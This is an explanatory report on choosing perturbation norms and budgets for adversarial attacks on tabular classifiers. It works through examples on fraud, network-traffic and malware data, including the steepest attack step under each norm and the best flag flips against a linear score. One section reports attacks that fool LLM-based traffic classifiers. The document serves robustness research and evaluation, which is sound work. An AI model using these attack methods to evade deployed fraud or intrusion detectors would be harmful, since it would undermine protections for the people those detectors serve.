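# Choosing perturbation norms for continuous, binary and mixed features in adversarial attacks

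## What does a perturbation budget measure?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model, intended to make the model give a wrong answer. Such attacks became well known after researchers found that a change too faint for a person to see could make an accurate image classifier mislabel a picture. Models that use tabular data, the rows of numbers and categories kept by banks, hospitals and network operators, can be attacked in the same way. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a fraud detector that flags a payment of 100 euros but accepts it when the amount is changed to 101.

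Most of this research needs a limit on how large a change the attacker may make. Researchers usually write the change as a list of numbers, δ, with one entry for each feature, or column, of the record. A norm is a formula that turns δ into a single size, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed. Several norms are in use, and they can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. If a record holds an account balance and a yes/no flag, the choice of norm can determine whether the attacker may change the flag at all.

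### Attackers and their limits

Write x for the original record, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. On the definition that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe as the most common, the altered record x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in the chosen norm.

The second condition, that the change be small, is newer than the field. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces published attacks on classifiers back to 2004, when the targets were spam filters and an attacker could change as much as every character of an e-mail. Researchers became interested in the smallest possible change about a decade later, when they discovered that surprisingly slight changes make deep neural networks fail. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", prefers a definition that doesn't require a small change. In *Defense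 Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he counts any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. One of his examples is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a strong vision model of the time tagged only as "material".

A budget is therefore an assumption about the attacker, and it belongs in the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), though the distinction disappears when there are only two classes, such as fraud and legitimate. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model's parameters (white-box) to only the answers it returns (black-box). The attacker may also be able to change only some of the features. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, for example, Simonetto,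 Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) hold 19 of the 47 features in their loan data fixed because the lender controls them. The budget limits how much the attacker can change the rest.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

Attacks use the norm in two different ways, which Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, call "constraint" and "optimized" perturbation:

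- **Fixed budget:** maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- **Smallest change:** minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

For each record, a fixed-budget attack either finds a change within the budget ε that fools the model or fails. A smallest-change attack needs no ε and returns the size of the smallest change it found that fools the model. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines its attack on structured records as a smallest-change attack, with distance measured in L2. Some methods combine the two approaches. MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm from Simonetto and colleagues, tries to shrink the change and also rejects any change larger than ε.

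The distances carry more information. Suppose that a model classifies five payments correctly, and that the smallest changes able to fool it have sizes 0.05, 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. With a budget of 0.2, three of the five payments survive, so the model's robust accuracy (the share of records it still gets right under any allowed change) is 60%. With a budget of 0.5 it is 40%, and with a budget of 1 it is 20%. In general

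robust accuracy at ε = the share of records whose smallest successful δ is larger than ε,

and one set of distances gives the whole curve. There is a catch, which is that real attacks only search. The distance they find may exceed the true minimum, and then the curve flatters the model.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue against measuring robustness at a single ε because which of two models is more robust can depend on the ε chosen. When they moved ε away from its usual value in a standard image benchmark, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They also criticise relying on a single norm, since a model that withstands a faint change spread over the whole input may be much weaker against a concentrated one.

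### The four measures

Nearly all budgets use one of these, for a δ with n entries:

- **L0** = the number of entries of δ that are not zero
- **L1** = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- **L2** = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- **L-infinity** = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

L1 and L2 both come from the formula (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p equal to 1 or 2. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit only that entry counts, which is why that norm is called L-infinity. L0 is called a norm only by custom, because doubling every change would double a true norm but does not double the number of changed entries. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) points out, in explaining the appeal of L2, that L0 also lacks a useful gradient, which a gradient-based attack needs.

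For any perturbation δ, L-infinity ≤ L2 ≤ L1. With n columns, a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 can have an L2 norm of up to 0.1 × √n and an L1 norm of up to 0.1 × n. The same ε therefore allows different amounts of change under different norms, and the difference grows with the number of columns.

### Features and scales

A continuous feature, such as a payment amount, can take any value in a range. A binary feature, or flag, can only be 0 or 1, so the only possible change is a flip. A category with several options, such as merchant type, is usually one-hot encoded, with one 0/1 column per option and a 1 in exactly one column. Changing the merchant type from the second of three options to the first turns [0, 1, 0] into [1, 0, 0]. Two columns change, so the change has L0 and L1 norms of 2, an L2 norm of about 1.41 and an L-infinity norm of 1. These norms are the same however similar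 or different the two merchant types are.

Continuous features arrive in different units, and a norm that adds euros to days is meaningless, so analysts rescale first. There are two usual ways:

- **Min-max scaling:** (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), which puts the observed range on 0 to 1.
- **Standardisation:** (value − mean) / standard deviation, which makes one unit equal to a typical spread.

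The choice of scaling can matter as much as the choice of norm. For example, if payments range from 0 to 10,000 euros with a standard deviation of 400 euros, a change of 0.05 is 500 euros after min-max scaling but 20 euros after standardisation. Such distributions are common because most payments are small and a few are large. If a paper reports ε without the scaling, readers can't tell how many euros the attacker may add to or subtract from a payment.

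Min-max scaling does at least limit the size of a perturbation. If all n features lie between 0 and 1, no change can have an L2 norm above √n. For Simonetto and colleagues, that maximum is about 6.9 on the loan data and about 27.5 on a set of network records with 756 features. Their attack budgets were 0.2 and 4, roughly 3% and 15% of those maximums. They chose 0.2 for the loans after trial runs, because they wanted both of their attacks to succeed often enough to test the defences fairly. That is a sensible way to design an experiment, but it gives little indication of whether a lender would consider a change of 0.2 small.

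### One payment, four changes

A payment record might have 25 features. Sixteen are continuous and min-max scaled, including the amount, the age of the account and the time since the last payment. The other nine are binary flags, such as whether the device is new or the card is foreign. Here are four changes an attacker might make to the record.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
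| A: move all 16 numbers by 0.05 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| B: flip one flag | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: move one number by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: flip three flags | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

For A, the L2 is √(16 × 0.05²) = √0.04 = 0.2. For D it is √3, or 1.73.

The norms rank the four changes differently. Nudging every number (A) is the smallest change under L2 and L-infinity but the largest under L0. Moving one number by half its range (C) is the smallest under L1. Under L0, C is the same size as flipping one flag, and under L-infinity, flipping one flag is the same size as flipping three.

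A budget turns each of these rankings into a rule about which perturbations are allowed. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 allows only A, and no flag can flip under it because a flip always has size 1. An L0 budget of 1 forbids A but allows either one flipped flag or a change of any size to one number. An L1 budget of 1 allows A, B or C. All three budgets are mathematically valid, but they describe different attackers. The L-infinity budget describes one who can change every number slightly, while the L0 budget describes one who can falsify a single field completely.

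*Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) compares norms for network records with 123 features. An L2 budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change one feature by 0.3 only if all the others stay fixed. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change all 123 features by that much, for a total L2 distance of 3.3. The paper uses L2 for this reason. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, found that the L2 distance of an attack held to an L-infinity limit could sometimes "explode".

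### From pixels to records

The practice of measuring attacks with norms comes from image research, where researchers wanted changes that a viewer would not notice but had no formula for what a viewer notices. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) explains that distances serve as approximations of human perception, which is hard to model. Norms suit pixels unusually well because pixel values all share one scale, from 0 to 255, and a small shift generally leaves a similar picture. The altered image is also still an image, whereas a slightly altered loan application may contain contradictory entries.

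The first paper on adversarial examples used L2, and the fast gradient sign method, an attack that soon followed, used L-infinity. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that on an image, L-infinity caps the change to each pixel but lets the attacker alter all of them, while L0 caps the number of altered pixels but not how much each one changes. Image researchers still state L-infinity budgets in steps of the brightness scale, which are fairly easy to picture. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) trains neural networks against changes of 8/255 on pictures of clothing and 24/255 on handwritten digits, and lists separate budgets for L2.

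Goodfellow argues that the perturbation budget is meant to keep the correct label fixed, a view that matters for tabular data. Having people label every attacked image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the original image's label and need some assurance that it still applies. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class, and Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes should be imperceptible. He also calls the whole exercise a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from most practical security.

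Goodfellow's evidence comes from handwritten digits. A 4 with random noise over the whole picture lies at an L2 distance of 4.8 from the original, while a 4 and a 9 from the same collection lie only 2.83 apart. Under L2, changing the digit is therefore a smaller change than adding some harmless noise. L-infinity gives the right order, with 0.3 for the noise and 1.0 for the change of digit. This is a good argument for L-infinity on pictures of digits, but Goodfellow says that the choice of norm depends heavily on the application, and that L-infinity is relevant mainly to recognising objects in images.

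Tabular research adopted the norms anyway. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 34 used them as an attack objective. The reviewers explain that norms fit the existing attack methods, many of them adapted from images, and that no standard alternative exists. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), an early and much-cited attack, used a weighted L2 norm, treated discrete features as continuous, and dropped categories that had no natural order. This avoided the question of how much a flip should count toward the size of a perturbation. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) offers L1, L2 and L-infinity as candidate measures of closeness, following the practice of existing attack algorithms.

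Neither of the two rationales for images transfers easily to tabular data. Changing employment status from "employed" to "unemployed", an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, alters only one field, the minimum possible under L0, but may turn a loan that deserves approval into one that deserves rejection. A small norm therefore does not guarantee that the right answer stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), a study of fraud detection, concludes that none of the usual norms fully meets the need to escape notice. It criticizes L2 for measuring overall distance and disregarding a very large change to an individual feature.

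### The three-part convention

A rule of thumb matches norms to feature types: L-infinity for continuous features, L1 for binary features, and L2 for a mixture. Simonetto and colleagues state the whole rule in one sentence, with the wording "By convention, one may prefer", and give no citation or argument for it. They then measure every change in L2 because all four of their datasets contain binary, integer and continuous features.

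Later work sometimes follows the rule of thumb. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, use L2 for a public ranking of tabular models. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes L2 as the typical choice for attacks in general but objects to it for tables. *CaFA* (2025), an attack tested on census records among other data, uses two budgets where the rule would prescribe a single L2 budget. It bounds L-infinity perturbations of standardised features at 1/30 and also limits the number of changed features. *TabAttackBench* runs both L2-based and L-infinity-based attacks on the same mixed data.

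*CaFA* also ran MoEvA2 for comparison and scored it in L-infinity. MoEvA2 did better on that score when it minimised L2 than when it minimised L-infinity itself, which the study calls unintuitive. A researcher may therefore choose the norm inside an attack for a good reason that is unrelated to what makes a change small.

The three-part rule is best called a pattern. One paper describes it as a convention and some practice fits it, but nobody seems to have derived it or tested it as a whole. The payment record gives some support to the first two parts, since L-infinity at least keeps every number close to its original value, and L1 on flags alone counts the flips. The case for L2 on mixed features is harder to see in the table, where altering 16 numbers gives an L2 distance of 0.2 and flipping a single flag gives 1.

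## Why is L-infinity used for continuous features, and when does it mislead?

Researchers like L-infinity for continuous features because a separate limit on each feature is simple to state and enforce. For a simple model, an exact formula also gives the most damaging change within those limits, and it shows the norm's drawback.

### The steepest step under each norm

Suppose that a fraud detector scores a payment by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding up the products. If g is the list of weights, a change δ raises the score by

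g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The perturbation δ that raises the score most within a budget of ε depends on the norm. The example in the table has four features with weights g = (4, −2, 2, 1) and a budget of ε = 0.1.

| Norm of the budget | Steepest step | Gain | Step in the example | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε·sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| L2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | 0.5 |
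| L1 | all of ε on the largest weight | ε‖g‖∞ | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

Under L-infinity, no entry of δ can exceed ε in absolute value, so feature i can add at most ε|gᵢ| to the score. The attacker reaches this maximum for every feature at once by raising features with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε. Under L1, the absolute changes can sum to at most ε, and the score rises most when the whole change goes to the feature with the largest absolute weight. Under L2, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when δ points in the direction of g.

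The norm in the gain column is the dual of the norm in the budget. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves the general rule from Hölder's inequality. It adds that if several features tie for the largest weight, an L1 attacker can split the budget among them in any proportion. L1 steps therefore change only one or a few entries, as *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) notes, while an L-infinity step changes all of them by the same amount.

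L-infinity has the largest gain in the table partly because its step is larger when measured by the other norms, at 0.2 in L2 and 0.4 in L1. Researchers who compare norms therefore give each its own budget. For example, *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) uses budgets of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 0.03 for L-infinity on small photographs.

For a neural network, g is the gradient of the loss, which measures how quickly the model's error grows as each feature increases. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives the same gain, ε times the dual norm of g, as an approximation for small changes. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives the approximation error as order ε², so halving ε should cut that error to about a quarter.

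How small ε has to be is less clear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it tested did not behave linearly between an input and its adversarial version, and were less linear in the direction of the sign step than in a random direction. The formulas are a good guide to which features a step will change, but a poor predictor of the damage from a large step.

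### Reasons for a separate limit on each feature

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the sign step, originally justified L-infinity on the grounds that many features have limited precision. If every entry of δ is smaller than that precision, a classifier has no good reason to treat the altered input differently. This supports a separate limit for each feature, because an error in a patient's temperature doesn't reduce how large the error in blood pressure can be.

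The precision argument works best for measurements. A thermometer that reads in tenths of a degree can't distinguish 37.02 from 37.04, so a tolerance of a few hundredths is easy to defend. But a byte count or an account balance is exact, so the argument doesn't support any tolerance for those features. Any ε above zero needs another justification, such as the size of change an attacker could make or an analyst would overlook.

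L-infinity is also convenient to compute with. Many attacks take a series of small steps, and when δ leaves the budget, they replace it with the nearest δ inside. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the procedure for each norm. Under L-infinity, the attack clips each entry independently to between −ε and ε. Under L2, it scales every entry of δ down by the same factor. Under L1, it has to sort the entries by size, subtract a common amount from each and set the smallest to zero. If δ is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), an L-infinity budget of 0.2 turns it into (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), while an L1 budget of 0.6 turns it into (0.4, 0.2, 0).

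Tran and colleagues call L-infinity the de facto threat model and attribute this mostly to problems with the alternatives: L0 is hard to optimise, L1 attacks leave conspicuous pixels, and L2 attacks are too weak. These reasons come from image research, and conspicuous pixels have no obvious counterpart in tabular data.

### Every feature may move at once

The gain under L-infinity is a sum over all the features, so it grows with their number. *Explaining and Harnessing* shows that for a score with n features and an average weight magnitude of m, the sign step raises the score by εmn, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. With ε at 0.05 and m at 0.2, the gain is 0.16 for 16 features and about 24 for 2,381.

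The second feature count, 2,381, comes from a real dataset. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on it to tell malware from harmless programs. They then took 100 of the programs and used verification software to try to prove that no change within a budget could alter the network's answer. They set the budget, ε, as a percentage of each feature's own range and varied which features could change. The last two columns show how many of the 100 programs one of the two verification tools certified.

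| Features that may change | Number of features | ε | No hidden layer | 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,381 | 0.1% | 19 | 34 |
| Continuous and discrete | 39 | 0.1% | 96 | 100 |
| Discrete only | 34 | 1% | 68 | 92 |
| Continuous only | 5 | 1% | 95 | 100 |
| Continuous only | 5 | 10% | 56 | 82 |

Robinette and colleagues take the jump from 19 to 96 as a sign that the type of feature matters. They want to perturb only features where a small change is meaningful, which rules out a 0.1% change to a flag. That aim is sensible, but the number of perturbed features also fell from 2,381 to 39. The model without a hidden layer is linear, so its worst case is exactly the sum in the formula, and keeping only 39 of the terms can't make that sum larger. Their conclusion that discrete features are more sensitive than continuous ones has the same problem, because they compared 34 discrete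 features with five continuous ones.

Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, compared attacks that move many features with one that moves a single feature at each step. The experiment used five collections of network traffic and allowed changes only to features that the sender controls directly. The targets were seven large language models, which read each traffic record as text, and two conventional classifiers. On the RT-IoT2022 collection, the sign-step attack, which moves many features, fooled the language models on 54% of the records they had classified correctly, while the single-feature attack fooled them on 0.5%. On CIC-IDS-2018, the figures were 69% and 38%.

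Li's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features, because Li built every attack on a separate model and then tried it on the targets. Li thinks that single-feature changes exploit quirks of the model used to build them. *TabAttackBench* is similarly ambiguous. It found L-infinity attacks particularly effective on mixed data, and suggests that they can make targeted changes to critical features without L2's limit on the total change. But its main L2 competitor, the Carlini–Wagner attack, had only ten steps in each of ten rounds, so a short search may explain part of the gap.

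An L-infinity budget also ignores whether the features move in a combination that occurs in practice, a fault that correlation-aware distances try to correct.

### What 0.05 means in bytes

An L-infinity budget of ε lets each feature change by up to ε times its range after min-max scaling, or ε times its standard deviation after standardisation. *CaFA* includes the range in the norm, which it defines as the largest value of |δᵢ|/Rᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to feature i and Rᵢ is that feature's range. The paper calls this norm "standardized", but it corresponds to what this report calls min-max scaling.

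Analysts often take logarithms of a feature before scaling it, and this changes what ε permits. Take a byte count that ranges from 0 to 100,000, with ε = 0.05. On the linear scale, the count can rise or fall by 5,000. If the analyst first replaces x with log(1 + x), ε becomes a limit on a ratio. The largest allowed value x′ satisfies

1 + x′ = (1 + x) × 100,001^0.05,

and the last factor is about 1.78.

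| Original bytes | Allowed on the linear scale | Allowed on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5,000 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 to 5,200 | about 112 to 356 |
| 50,000 | 45,000 to 55,000 | about 28,100 to 88,900 |

A paper would report "L-infinity, ε = 0.05" whether it used a linear or a log scale for byte counts, but the two scales allow different changes. On the linear scale, a 200-byte message can become 26 times as long, while a 50,000-byte transfer can change by only a tenth. The log scale allows smaller increases than the linear scale for counts below about 6,400 bytes and larger ones above that. An empty message can't gain a single byte on the log scale. The linear scale suits an attacker who can add a fixed amount of padding to any message, and the log scale suits one who can stretch or shrink traffic by some factor.

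Scaling also affects how much each feature contributes to the gain. If one scaled unit of feature i equals Rᵢ raw units, the gain under L-infinity is ε(R₁|g₁| + … + Rₙ|gₙ|), where gᵢ is the weight on feature i in raw units. Doubling the range that the analyst assumes for a feature doubles the raw change that ε permits and, for a fixed linear model, that feature's contribution to the gain.

### Outliers and narrow spreads

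Min-max scaling sets a feature's range by its smallest and largest values. If one transfer of 10 million bytes enters the data, the change allowed by ε = 0.05 on the linear scale grows from 5,000 bytes to 500,000, and the 200-byte message can become 500,200 bytes long. On the log scale, the message's maximum length rises only from 356 bytes to about 449.

Real traffic has tails at least this long. *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz, 2026) reports that the count of bytes sent in NSL-KDD, an old but popular collection of network records, ranges from 0 to about 89.5 million. Its 99th percentile is only about 72,000. If that full range is scaled linearly, ε = 0.05 permits a change of nearly 4.5 million bytes, about 62 times the 99th percentile. If the 99th percentile is the top of the scale instead, the same ε permits a change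 of about 3,600 bytes.

Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz, who studied anomaly detection rather than attacks, took logarithms of such features to keep their calculations stable. Their system also refits the scaling to the current data whenever it retrains, so a fixed ε would represent a different number of bytes after each retraining.

A feature with a narrow spread can have the same problem without a long tail. Suppose body temperatures in a hospital's records range from 30 to 42 degrees Celsius but mostly lie near 37, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After min-max scaling, ε = 0.05 allows a change of 0.6 degrees, which is too large to fit the precision argument because it can turn a normal 37.5 into a fever of 38.1. After standardisation, the same ε allows a change of 0.025 degrees, which does fit because a thermometer that reads in tenths would not show it.

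### Whole numbers

Counts can change only in whole steps. If the number of late payments ranges from 0 to 12, a min-max budget of 0.05 allows a change of 0.6, so the feature can't change at all. The same budget lets a count with a range of 0 to 10,000 change by up to 500 in either direction. *CaFA* rounds such features to whole numbers, and with its budget of 1/30, any count with a range below 30 effectively can't change.

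An attack that doesn't round whole-number features can succeed with impossible records, such as one with 3.4 packets. Li left fractions in place, then measured the effect of rounding them on NSL-KDD, where 17 of the features the attack can change are whole numbers. Rounding had no measurable effect at ε = 0.01, but it cut the success rate by 3.6% at 0.05 and by 22–26% at 0.15 and above. Since rounding cancels any change of less than half a unit, the successes at 0.01 presumably came from counts with wide ranges.

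L-infinity can mislead when a feature's whole numbers are labels rather than quantities. One of Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz's datasets records the requests that programs make to the Linux operating system, with a code from 0 to about 340 for each type of request. After min-max scaling, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 would let an attack replace any code with another up to 17 places away, even though a nearby code may stand for an unrelated request.

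### Budgets in two 2026 experiments

Li is unusual in converting ε into raw units. Under the study's min-max scaling, an ε of 0.05 allows a change of several thousand bytes on a volume feature with a range of about 100,000. The same ε allows a change of 0.05 on a flag, which produces an invalid value. Li tests budgets from 0.01 to 0.5, considers those below 0.15 plausible for most traffic features, and treats 0.3 and 0.5 as upper bounds to explore. The table gives the share of correctly classified records on which the sign-step attack succeeded.

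| Traffic collection | Language models, ε = 0.01 | Language models, ε = 0.5 | Conventional, ε = 0.01 | Conventional, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 27.4% | 28.9% | 8.7% | 21.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 23.0% | 34.5% | 9.0% | 27.5% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 70.9% | 75.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 46.6% | 58.3% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 17.4% | 33.8% |

A budget 50 times larger made surprisingly little difference for the language models. They may be so fragile that almost any change to the text disrupts their predictions. Or 1% of the range may already be a large change for a typical record. With the NSL-KDD range that Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz report, 1% would be 895,000 bytes.

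Li also tried random changes of the same size on one language model at ε = 0.15. On RT-IoT2022, the random changes succeeded 45% of the time and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. On HIKARI-2021, the rates were 9% and 13%. If random changes do nearly as well as an attack, the budget is generous for that model, even if ε looks small.

In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained small neural networks on standardised features from two datasets, phishing websites (30 features) and UNSW-NB15 (42 features), and tested ten L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3. On the phishing data, a single sign step at 0.3 reduced accuracy from 91% to 30%. One of the most influential features was the number of dashes in a web address. A budget of 0.3 standard deviations lets the attack add or remove a whole dash only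 if that feature's standard deviation is above 3.3.

The study also ran an iterative attack, which should be stronger than a single step, but accuracy fell only to about 72%. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to how scaling and clipping interact. A simpler explanation is that the attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its starting point, a third of the 0.3 budget.

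Their results for adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data, are also hard to accept as evidence of robustness. The retrained UNSW-NB15 model was 73% accurate on unaltered records, but across the budgets it averaged 78% under the single-step attack and 92% under the iterative attack. Since accuracy was higher under attack, the attacks weren't finding the worst-case perturbations.

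The budgets in this study and in the malware study look very different but can be the same size. The widest continuous feature in the malware data spans about 305 standard deviations. For that feature, Robinette and colleagues' budgets of 0.1% and 10% of the range allow changes of about 0.3 and 30 standard deviations. The smaller budget matches Rajhans and Khawarey's maximum of 0.3.

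## Why are changes to binary features counted with L1?

An L-infinity budget limits each feature separately, so it can't limit how many binary features an attack flips. Every flip has size 1, so a budget below 1 forbids them all and a budget of 1 permits them all. An L1 budget can allow one flip but not two, because each flip adds 1 to the total. L0 and L2 budgets can also do this, and on purely binary records all three norms can express exactly the same limits. The best reason to prefer L1 is that many attacks pass through values between 0 and 1 as they search for a change.

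### L-infinity on flags

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, compared twelve attacks on malware detectors whose input features were all binary. They chose L0 over L-infinity because L-infinity equals 1 after any change. Against a detector with 500 features, one attack changed an average of 1.89 features and got 33% of the malicious apps past the detector. Another attack, MalGAN, changed an average of 227 features and got none past it. The L-infinity size of an altered app is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the difference in how many features changed.

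Image researchers once saw an advantage in using L-infinity to limit the change to each pixel. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) points out that images of handwritten digits are essentially black and white, so an L-infinity budget of about 0.1 prevents an attacker from turning one digit into another. That suits Goodfellow's aim of keeping the correct label fixed. The attacker can still change the image within this budget by making pixels faintly grey, but the same budget allows no change to a binary feature, which has no valid value between 0 and 1.

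Small budgets cause a similar problem for certificates, or proofs of robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies L2 distances up to 0.15. It calls the certificate conservative for flags, since a change that small always rounds back to the original value. But flipping a flag moves the input a distance of 1, which the certificate doesn't cover.

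### The same limits under three norms

If a change flips k flags, then k entries of δ are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Therefore

L0 = k,  L1 = k,  L2 = √(k × 1²) = √k.

For a record with nine flags, such as the binary part of the payment record, these budgets are equivalent:

| Most flips allowed | L0 or L1 budget | L2 budget | L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | anything below 1 |
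| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 1.73 | none |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The number of flips, k, is the Hamming distance. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, equate it with L0, and *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) uses the fact that it equals the square of L2. Since L2 is therefore √k, which rises with k, an attack that seeks the smallest change has the same best answer under L0, L1 and L2.

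Switching between L1 and L2 does require restating the budget, since a budget of 3 allows three flips under L1 but nine under L2. L1 is also easier to interpret, because every flip adds the same amount. Under L2, the first flip adds 1 and the hundredth adds only about 0.05.

### Values between 0 and 1

Many attacks follow the model's gradient in small steps, as if every feature were continuous. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) notes that in discrete spaces such attacks pass through infeasible points. Warzyński (2018) ran into this problem with a detector of unusual network traffic. In *Limitations for features*, he told the mailing list of CleverHans, a software library for adversarial attacks, that the sign-step attack had given his binary features values such as 0.7 and 0.3. Nicolas Papernot suggested using the sign of the gradient to decide which binary features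 to set to 1 or 0. Warzyński then asked how to treat binary and numerical features differently in the same model, but nobody in the thread answered.

The usual remedy for fractional values is to round them at the end, with values of 0.5 or more becoming 1. But the norm of the fractional change can be a poor estimate of the number of flips after rounding. For example, if all the flags start at 0, an attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can raise four of them to 0.5, and all four will round to 1.

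| Fractional change | L0 | L1 | L2 | Flips after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on each of five flags | 5 | 2 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.5 on each of four flags | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 on each of two flags | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

All three changes use the whole L1 budget, but they produce zero, four and two flips. L2 is even looser. An L2 budget of 1.41 allows two flips on valid records, but an attack can use it to move eight flags by 0.5 each, and all eight then round to 1. Researchers therefore need to measure the change again after rounding.

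Randomised rounding turns a value of 0.7 into 1 with a probability of 70%. Each flag therefore flips with a probability equal to its fractional change, so the expected number of flips equals the L1 norm of the perturbation. This is an advantage of L1 over the other norms, but the actual number of flips can differ from the expected number. If five flags each move by 0.4, the expected number of flips is 2, yet there is an 8% chance of no flips and a 32% chance of three or more.

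Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, used both kinds of rounding on Windows programs described by 22,761 flags. They chose 50 steps of 0.02 so that a flag could move almost all the way from 0 to 1 and remain changed after rounding. These steps add up to an L-infinity budget of 1, which doesn't limit the number of flips. With a budget of 0.3 and a rounding threshold of 0.5, the attack could not have changed any flags.

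### The best flips for a linear score

If the score is a weighted sum, an attacker can find the best flips exactly. For a flag with value xᵢ and weight wᵢ, a flip from 0 to 1 adds wᵢ to the score, and a flip from 1 to 0 subtracts wᵢ. Both cases fit one formula:

gain from flipping flag i = wᵢ(1 − 2xᵢ).

Here is an example with five flags, where the attacker wants to raise the score.

| Flag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
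|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −2 | 1 | −4 | 1.5 |
| Current value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from a flip | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 1.5 |

The gain from one flip doesn't depend on the others, so the total gain is the sum of the individual gains. If a set of k flips leaves out a flag with a larger gain than one it includes, swapping the two improves the total. The attacker should therefore choose the k flips with the largest gains, leaving out any with negative gains. With two flips allowed, the attacker chooses flags 1 and 2 and gains 5. With four allowed, the attacker should use only three, because the fourth would lower the score.

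An attack that allows fractional values finds the same answer under L1. With a budget of 2, it flips flag 1 completely and then flag 2, which uses up the budget. Under the matching L2 budget of 1.41, the best fractional change is 1 on flag 1, 0.8 on flag 2 and 0.6 on flag 5. Its gain of 5.5 is higher than any two flips can achieve, and rounding it gives three flips, one more than the budget allows. The strongest argument for the convention is therefore that, for a linear score and a whole-number budget, L1 leads directly to a valid record, while L2 may not.

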